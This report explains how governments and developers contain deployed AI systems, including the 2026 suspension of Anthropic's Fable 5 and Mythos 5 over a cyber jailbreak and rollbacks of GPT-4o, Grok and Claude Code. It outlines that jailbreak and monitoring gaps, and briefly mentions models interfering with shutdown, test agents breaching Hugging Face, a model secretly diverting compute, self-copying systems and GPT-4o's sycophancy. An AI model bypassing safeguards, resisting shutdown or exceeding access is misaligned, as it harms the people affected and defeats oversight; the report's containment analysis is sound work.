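# How governments can stop or limit a harmful AI system already in use

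## What it takes to contain an AI system in use

Containment means stopping or limiting the harm from an AI system already in use. The harm can come from users who use the system for fraud or attacks, from a fault that nobody found in testing, or from software that takes actions its developer did not intend. Safety testing and licensing rules mostly apply before release, while containment begins afterwards, when the system has paying customers and often other software that depends on it.

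Governments seldom run the machines involved. Private firms control most of the practical ways to contain an AI system, such as closing an account, switching off a server or deleting a file. These firms include the system's developer, the cloud provider that rents out the computing, the website that distributes the file, the app store and the payment company. A government can order, ask or threaten a firm, but someone at the firm has to carry the measure out.

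### Authority and capacity

Whether a state may order an AI system to stop is a separate question from whether the system will stop if ordered. The popular term "kill switch" blurs the two because people use it for both a technical shutdown capability and a legal power to order a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of stopping powers from railways to AI, opens with a case in which the answers differed. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

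*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, similarly distinguishes technical from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in practice monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. Legal power alone may not be enough, because an official who has it may still learn of the danger too late to use it.

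Perez looked for both kinds of failure in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents under rules he had set in advance. He kept 1,213 of them, and in 972 of those, about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, someone had a usable stop and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. For agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, technology was missing more often (30 cases) than authority (5 cases).

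The overall result depends heavily on Perez's convention of counting deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, as he acknowledges. The database also holds only reported incidents, so it is unlikely to include cases where stopping a system prevented harm without attracting attention. The figures for agentic systems are small and rest on his least reliable classification. Of the 30 technical gaps, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, too few to show whether authority or technology is the usual obstacle to containing them.

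### Models, weights and agents

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful outputs. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors and calculates a response to the user's input. Engineers call this inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

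Containment depends heavily on who has a copy of the model's weights. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud provider controls. Users reach it through a website or an app, and other software reaches it through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns the model's answers. If the developer withdraws a hosted model, every user loses it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it independently, and people who already have a copy keep it even if the developer deletes its own. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers only models whose developer still controls access. It describes the restrictions it recommends as largely unenforceable for open models.

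An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, using tools, accounts or other software. Perez separates the model inside an agent from the program that runs it. When told to send an email, the model only produces a request, which the program carries out using its email account. The program is ordinary software, so an administrator can stop it by revoking its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let it use a service), closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. This is an important advantage of containment, because experiments have found models that interfere with shutdown commands. It holds only where the agent cannot alter these controls or find a way around them.

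### One request, from app to chip

Suppose a traveller asks an app on her phone to book a train ticket. The app's maker has no model of its own and pays to use one that another company hosts.

The request goes first to the app maker's server, and the app maker can refuse it by closing the traveller's account. An app store can act earlier by declining to offer the app to new users. The app maker's program then forwards the request to the model developer's API with a key that identifies the app maker as a customer. The developer can reject the key, limit how many requests it accepts, or filter the text. It may know little about the traveller herself, and O'Brien and colleagues note that users of downstream applications are harder to identify unless the firms check identities and share data.

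The developer's software then passes the request to a server that holds the weights, often in a cloud provider's data centre. The cloud provider can suspend the developer's account or shut down the servers. It already records each customer's computing use because it bills by the hour for each chip. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a cloud provider may be able to remove a model completely, but that only the developer can restrict particular features.

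Processors on the server calculate the answer. A chip maker can decline to sell processors and a government can restrict their export, but as Perez points out, export controls govern who acquires the hardware, not what it does afterwards. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should require valid authorisation to work. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The only layer below the chip is the electricity supply, and cutting it stops the machines on site and may destroy the logs that investigators need.

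The app maker's program receives the model's answer, then contacts the railway and pays. The railway can reject the booking, and the payment company can reject the charge. Any service on this route is a chokepoint if many uses must pass through it and its operator can refuse them. A popular model's API is a chokepoint, but one ticket app among dozens hardly is.

A refusal at one point may leave the rest of the system running. If the developer stops the model from answering, the app's program can still carry out instructions it has already received. If the cloud provider shuts down the program's server, the model remains available to every other customer, and the app maker can start the program again elsewhere. No refusal cancels a ticket the traveller has already bought. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. An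 off switch is enough when someone recognises the danger in time, can locate it in accessible components, and can interrupt them without creating a greater hazard.

### Measures short of shutdown

Withdrawing a hosted model ends access for all users and is the most disruptive step its developer can take. O'Brien and colleagues introduced the idea of a graduated set of alternatives, with a procedure for choosing among them, and called the measures "deployment corrections". They took the procedure from cybersecurity practice and much of the list from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating dangerous models.

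| Measure | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users, or applications built on the model |
| Capability limits | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can process at once, stop customers from training it further, or reduce its autonomy |
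| Use restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version, or cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut power to the servers, destroy the model, or bar its return until an independent review |

A developer can combine these measures, for example by limiting the public to a slower service while approved hospitals and energy companies keep normal access. This helps partly because a firm whose only option is shutdown may hesitate to use it. Shutdown can break customers' products and send them to a competitor, and in some industries an interruption could cause deaths. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to pull models as more applications depend on them. They therefore want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and safety-critical customers to keep a fallback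 such as an older model, conventional software or human staff.

Their hypothetical incidents also show where milder measures fall short. In one, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past the filters on another company's hosted model. That company considers keeping access open for approved customers but cuts off everyone, because the attackers could break into the approved accounts. In another, a model secretly diverts computing power from other users. Its developer will not roll back to an earlier version until staff know whether that version behaves the same way, since rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault.

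The framework is a planning document from 2023, and its incidents are invented, so it offers no evidence of how well the measures work under pressure. It has still influenced the language lawmakers use. The main section of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, has "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title.

### Time to contain

Time to contain is the time from when the harm starts until it stops, and it has four stages. Detection lasts until someone notices the harm. Attribution lasts until someone knows which system is responsible and who controls it. Decision lasts until a person with authority, or an automatic rule, chooses a measure. Execution lasts until the measure takes effect.

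In a hypothetical fraud, a criminal group starts using an agent built on a hosted model at 9 a.m. on a Monday to send false invoices to small businesses. Each victim sees only one odd bill, and a bank's fraud team doesn't connect the complaints until 3 p.m. on Thursday, 78 hours after the start. Nothing in the invoices identifies the model, so the bank and the police ask several developers to search their records. One developer finds a matching account at 5 p.m. on Friday, so attribution takes 26 hours. The developer's staff spend two more hours checking that the account does not belong to a security company running a test, then revoke its key in five minutes.

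The total is 106 hours and five minutes. Execution takes only five minutes of that, so an instant shutdown button would save little, while a bank that noticed the pattern in half the time would save 39 hours. Containment does not return the money businesses have already paid on the invoices. If the group opens another account, the process starts again, though the developer now knows what to search for.

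Real incidents also point to the early stages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate for a system it improved with hindsight. Anthropic's published tests of automated detection are less encouraging. Of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, its monitoring caught only eight in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten.

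Firms can shorten the decision stage by settling in advance who may act. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the head of the security team shuts a model down before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the response plan allows it. OpenAI has gone further by making a pause the default. According to Axios, its responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Faster decisions lead to more mistakes, and staff learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

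Defenders can sometimes stop an attack before they know its source. Hugging Face did so in the July intrusion, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. A victim that controls its own systems can shut an attacker out of them, but the attacker can still try elsewhere.

### Who is there to act

How long execution takes, and which measures are available at all, depends largely on who is running the system. Three situations recur.

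The easiest case is a hosted model whose developer cooperates. The full range of measures is available, and the government may contribute mainly information, either a warning that an account is dangerous or technical evidence that the firm cannot collect. But a firm that restricts its product can lose customers to less cautious competitors. The German broadcaster DW observed in July 2026 that the US bill, even if passed, would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

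If the developer is unwilling to act, or is abroad and beyond the reach of the government's orders, officials have to turn to other firms the service relies on, such as the cloud provider, the app store, the payment company or the internet providers that connect users to it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with action against illegal drug markets online, where the authorities shut down the servers even though the owners often remain anonymous. These firms can usually cut a service off but cannot make it safer, and the operator may find another supplier. Execution, which took five minutes in the invoice fraud, can then become the longest stage.

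In the third situation, no operator exists to receive an order. Thousands of people may be running copies of an open-weight model on their own machines, or, in a case that researchers plan for, a system may have copied itself onto computers without their owners' knowledge. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes containment here as acting on the infrastructure the system needs, so that it can no longer operate freely even if it survives. Feasibility depends heavily on scale. O'Brien and colleagues observe that most large deployments, including those of open models, run on cloud providers' hardware, so a provider can usually switch off a large service built on downloaded weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise judges shutdown relatively straightforward when a system is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread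 to personal computers. For the harder case, the paper offers only subjects for further research, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, both of which would themselves do serious damage.

The situation can change during an incident. If someone steals a hosted model's weights, its developer may be willing to help but unable to control the stolen copy.

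## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order to Anthropic was the first use of US export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Containment was easier because the company was American, its models were hosted, and it obeyed the order the same evening, though it objected publicly. The models were offline for almost three weeks.

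### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

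Anthropic reported in the models' system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). With its classifiers running, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Anyone who got past the classifiers completely would have had a much stronger hacking tool than the one Anthropic meant to sell.

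Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The department restricted the model three days after it went on sale.

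### From Amazon's tests to the order

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models to cloud customers. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, producing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to the Financial Times, Amazon took these findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the issue with senior officials. Nolan dates this to Thursday 11 June, and the Financial Times to Friday. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

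The danger was therefore revealed by a knowledgeable business partner with every means of examining the product, not by a victim or a government monitor. Officials may have had another reason to worry. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion inside the government that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish how officials had formed this suspicion, and Anthropic told the outlet that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. If the suspicion was right, misuse began before the government acted, but nobody has published a start date, so the time taken to contain it cannot be measured. Otherwise, there was no known misuse to contain.

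Officials first tried persuasion. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, describes three calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about six senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was limited to one method and posed no serious threat. The National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision.

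The two sides describe these talks differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he refused. A senior official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic told Fortune that officials had given the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had never mentioned a national security threat before. These accounts are compatible if the ultimatum came first and set off the calls, as Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also places the 90-minute demand before the formal letter, but the Financial Times says the company had 90 minutes to comply with the order.

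Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had turned down a request and then obeyed an order within hours, although it thought the order was mistaken. Informal pressure had failed even though the company regularly worked with the government on safety testing and its chief executive was publicly calling for mandatory tests of AI models. Plans that rely on voluntary cooperation in an emergency have to allow for a developer that sincerely disagrees about the danger.

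### Why a ban on foreign nationals stopped everyone

The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Export controls regulate what may go to foreigners, so the department restricted foreigners' access to the models. Anthropic says it disabled them for all customers because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

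Online services commonly estimate a user's location from the connection or billing address, and can block whole countries on that basis. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China. But the ban depended on nationality, which a user's location doesn't establish. It covered an Indian engineer working in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris, so blocking by location would have allowed the engineer and blocked the American. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

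To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have had to collect and check each user's proof of citizenship, tie it to an account and prevent account sharing. It would also have needed app makers and employers to cooperate, since each appears to Anthropic as a single customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, therefore advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

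Anthropic kept more information about Fable users than about users of its other models. It required buyers to let it store their prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Those records can help staff find an account being used for an attack, but they do not establish anyone's citizenship.

Even with a working check, someone who wanted Fable for an attack could have used an American's account, while honest foreign customers lost access. The user restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues describe face the same general problem. A developer can block a person or group only if it can already identify them, and building that ability takes longer than an emergency allows.

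It is not known whether officials expected the ban to take the models offline for everyone. They are unlikely to have been disappointed, because Sacks says withdrawal was one of the two things they had asked for.

### How quickly the other companies' copies stopped

Several companies sold access to Fable 5. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered it through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, and through a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Microsoft sold it through its Foundry service and in GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers. Google's cloud also offered it from 9 June. Withdrawing it only from Anthropic's website would have left most of these routes open.

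Outage records allow a partial reconstruction of the evening. The monitoring service IsDown copied Anthropic's outage notice in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Amazon's in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). *AI Gateway* (2026), from a similar service called Pingoru, records the effect on Netlify, a web-hosting company whose customers could reach Fable through its systems. IsDown's pages give no time zone, so the conversion below assumes UTC.

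| Eastern time | Event | Time since the letter | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive | – | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | 3 h 29 min | IsDown |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min | IsDown |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost Fable | About 4 h 40 min | Axios |
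| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that requests to Fable are failing | 11 h 4 min | Pingoru |

Anthropic and Amazon took the models offline in under five hours, but Anthropic seems to have missed the 90-minute deadline. Even counting from the letter, the deadline passed at 6:51 p.m., two hours before the company announced the suspension.

GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across all versions of Copilot on the same day. The timing at Google and in Microsoft Foundry is less certain. Both must have stopped offering the model at some point, because Anthropic promised on 30 June to re-enable access on "AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry". But Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the model's arrival on 9 June and have no entry for a suspension in the next two weeks, and Microsoft's launch announcement does not mention one either. The State of AI's *The Amazon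 phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), an online article less authoritative than the companies' own notices, reports that Bedrock, Foundry and Copilot all lost the model at once and that running sessions began to fail.

US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies "were still using Anthropic's most advanced models", which is hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown. The article does not name those models or say whether the use continued after Friday evening, so the quote may refer to earlier versions.

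Amazon's notice attributes the revocation to a request from Anthropic, and Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* gave the same explanation. The government had dealt with one company, and that company's distributors followed its instructions as they would in any product withdrawal. The government did not have to force a cloud provider to cut off an unwilling developer, enforce its order in court, or find a firm hiding abroad. The five hours are good evidence of how fast a willing American developer can withdraw a model, but not of how long a withdrawal would take in other cases.

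### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic based its case on what Amazon's researchers had obtained. In its 12 June statement, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, publicly known vulnerabilities that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for recalling a model would essentially stop new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards can be bypassed in some way.

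By 30 June Anthropic had tested the claim about rivals more fully. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working exploit. The later account was less favourable to Anthropic in one respect, because it disclosed that Fable had produced exploit code, which the first account had not mentioned.

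Anthropic also explained how a jailbreak could succeed without doing much harm. It had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It said Amazon's technique had entered this margin and unlocked only routine defensive work that many models do every day, and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

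Officials still maintained, according to Fortune, that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios, Nolan reports, that the government did not see the same risk in other companies' models because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. This partly answers the comparison with rivals, because a safeguard failure that exposes ordinary abilities in an ordinary model could in principle expose the stronger model underneath Fable. Anthropic's tests do not entirely rule that out, since they reproduced the results in Amazon's report and could not show everything a determined attacker might have extracted with the same method.

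The disagreement is therefore about whether a government should judge a jailbreak by its demonstrated results or by the abilities of the model behind the safeguard. The published evidence on the results favours Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government presented its evidence to the company verbally and has not published the NSA's review, so outsiders have only the government's conclusion to compare with Anthropic's experiments.

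Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that jailbreaks cannot be fully fixed and that officials should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. If so, the order did little to improve safety. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that restricting one American model when others can do the same work brings no security gain and pushes users towards models that no US authority can patch, monitor or switch off. Before officials restrict a hosted American model, she would require them to show that the ability in question is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

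### The cost to customers and allies

Customers had little or no warning. GitHub apologised for the disruption and pointed its users to Opus 4.8 and other Claude models, none of which the order affected. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before, which limited the disruption. Businesses that had already moved work to Fable had to move it back. Some firms further down the chain were slow to tell their own customers, as the eleven hours at Netlify suggest.

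The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it went offline. Nolan and Maldonado both report his statement, but neither mentions harm to patients or estimates lost business. The larger effect may be a loss of confidence. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers, keep spare capacity and hesitate before building the most capable American models into critical operations. Her forecast is plausible but unconfirmed.

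Allied governments had more to lose than most customers because some relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it shut allies out just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and had to assess what the directive meant for its citizens. Selected Indian government agencies had also recently received access to Mythos, according to sources quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

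European politicians concluded that they should depend less on American suppliers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* found the American position inconsistent. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the order had told US security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their people depended on, yet the order compelled Anthropic to do this to allied governments.

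A government that uses this power also weakens it, because a future American order will not reach foreign customers that have moved to a supplier in their own country or to an open-weight model.

### The terms of return

Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would need weeks of research and might not prevent new jailbreaks, while a US official said that a patch could end the stand-off. Both were roughly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's specific technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

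The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put their number at around 100. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, writing that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as quickly as possible. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) noted that Mythos 5 stayed limited to the roughly 100 approved organisations even after the controls were lifted.

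Maldonado sees the Mythos arrangement as proof that the government had narrower options from the start. The argument is strong for Mythos, because few organisations had the model and officials could have asked for a list of them on the first day. It does not apply to Fable, because a department can vet 100 institutions in two weeks but cannot vet what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of users. The Mythos arrangement also avoided the problem that had defeated the original order, since checking whether a known organisation is on a list is far easier than establishing an individual's citizenship.

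In return Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it opens up
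- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

Such a scale would help in a repeat of the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, and officials would have had to say where they disagreed. But Anthropic proposed the scale after losing its best model for nearly three weeks, and it has an interest in what counts as serious. It plans to use the ratings to decide how urgently to respond. They include no level at which a government should step in, and Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

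Maldonado wrote in July that the matter was settled in private letters, with no published account of what had triggered the action or what had satisfied the government. She would have preferred a procedure like the one software companies use for security flaws, in which the government would tell the developer in confidence, allow a fixed period for a repair and escalate only if the repair failed. She wants the administration or Congress to put such a procedure in writing, with written notice and a route of appeal. Without one, she warns, companies may become less open about weaknesses in their models. Amazon's warning led to the recall of a product in which it had invested billions, and the next company to find a flaw may consider that before reporting it to the government.

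The secrecy also makes it hard to judge the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The two were in litigation over the dispute when the order came. Sacks denied that the order was connected to it, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that events were proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out of his department. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

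An administration official told Axios that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release. The executive order signed ten days before the Fable directive provided only for voluntary cooperation, with no mechanism for stopping a release. Developers know that the government can take a model off the market in an evening, but they do not know which findings would lead it to do so again.

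## How fast a developer can withdraw its own model: GPT-4o and other cases

The June order required Anthropic to switch off a model that it considered safe. More often, a developer changes or withdraws a model because it has found a fault, without government involvement. These cases show how fast a firm acts when it wants to, and a government can hardly expect a firm to act faster under orders.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

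In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes one person's report on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

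The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model towards the ones that score higher. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

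Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good but did not measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later said this was the wrong call.

The rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. OpenAI does not say when the first complaints arrived. Late on Sunday night its engineers changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post of 29 April in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,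 said that all free users had the earlier version again and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day.

### How a rollback works

Engineers can edit a system prompt in minutes because it is text. OpenAI says its Sunday edit reduced much of the harm, though it gives no figures. A prompt changes a model's behavior without changing its weights, so the model's underlying tendency to flatter remained.

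To remove that tendency, OpenAI had to restore the old weights. Training alters the weights as a whole, so nobody can simply delete the effect of one scoring change and keep the rest. The April update also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the rollback removed those improvements too.

The developer must therefore have kept the earlier weights, together with the prompt, filters and software that worked with them. Storing these files costs little, but running the old model for millions of people takes many processors, and most of them are running the new one. A developer with spare servers can load the old model on them and then move users over. Without spare servers, it has to convert the existing ones in batches, and each batch is out of service while it reloads.

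Engineers then send a small share of requests to the old version, check for errors and delays, and increase the share if there are no problems. OpenAI says it took 24 hours to do this so that ChatGPT would stay stable and no new problems would be introduced. A developer facing a more serious danger could switch the model off first and leave users with a weaker one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in under five hours.

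OpenAI offers its models through an API as well as through ChatGPT. Companies that use the API often choose a fixed version, identified by its date, because a change in the model's behaviour can break their products. If that version is faulty, restoring an older one in ChatGPT does not help them, and the faulty version keeps running until the developer withdraws it separately. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said on its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the model would remain available in the API. *Farewell, GPT-4o*, a blog post by the vendor Context Studios, reports that one API name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", had a separate end date four days after the ChatGPT retirement.

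Copies of a model on partners' clouds may be withdrawn on a different timetable. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and at the time of the retirement a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether the Azure copies would be retired too (Patel, 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). He needed to switch before his live service went down. An official who hears that a developer has withdrawn a model should ask which versions and from which services.

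A developer can also train a corrected replacement, which takes longer and can introduce other faults. In October 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, with a version that flatters less and gives shorter answers, three weeks after releasing the earlier one. Infobae reports that, on all six of OpenAI's measures, the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced. It still made fewer than the model from August. Its score on the company's test of mental-health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68.

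### Grok and Claude Code

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the behaviour to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which had accidentally restored discarded instructions. The instructions led Grok to draw on other users' posts, including extremist ones.

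The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific, or early evening on the US east coast. xAI paused Grok's public replies that evening, but users could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Most of the harm came from posts that anyone on X could read, so pausing public replies suited the problem. xAI could also do this without knowing the cause or preparing another model. OpenAI had kept its service running during the repair and needed longer.

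xAI later deleted the old instructions and said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement carried by the radio station KOST 103.5. Musk's explanation was less reassuring. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. Both accounts could be true if the old instructions triggered a weakness that was already in the model. In that case, deleting them removed the trigger and left the weakness. xAI published its new system prompt, which allowed outsiders to check the instructions but not the training.

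A case from 2026 took far longer to resolve. Claude Code is Anthropic's assistant for programmers, and in March and April its users complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, which LeadDev lists by date:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did, so that it would answer faster.
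- On 26 March a bug began making the model discard its earlier reasoning in the middle of a session.
- On 16 April a new instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions, which measurably reduced the quality of its code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the reported symptoms varied widely because each of the three changes affected different users at different times. Anthropic had made the first change deliberately, so engineers had no malfunction to find. The company fixed the last one on 20 April. None of the changes affected the API.

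The table sets out the stages of time to contain for the three cases, from the companies' own accounts and press reports.

| Stage | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm starts | Thursday 24 April | Monday 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April |
| Detection | About three days | Less than 16 hours | Complaints over about six weeks |
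| Attribution | Little or no extra time | Immediate, as Grok posted under its own name | About a month to find the three causes |
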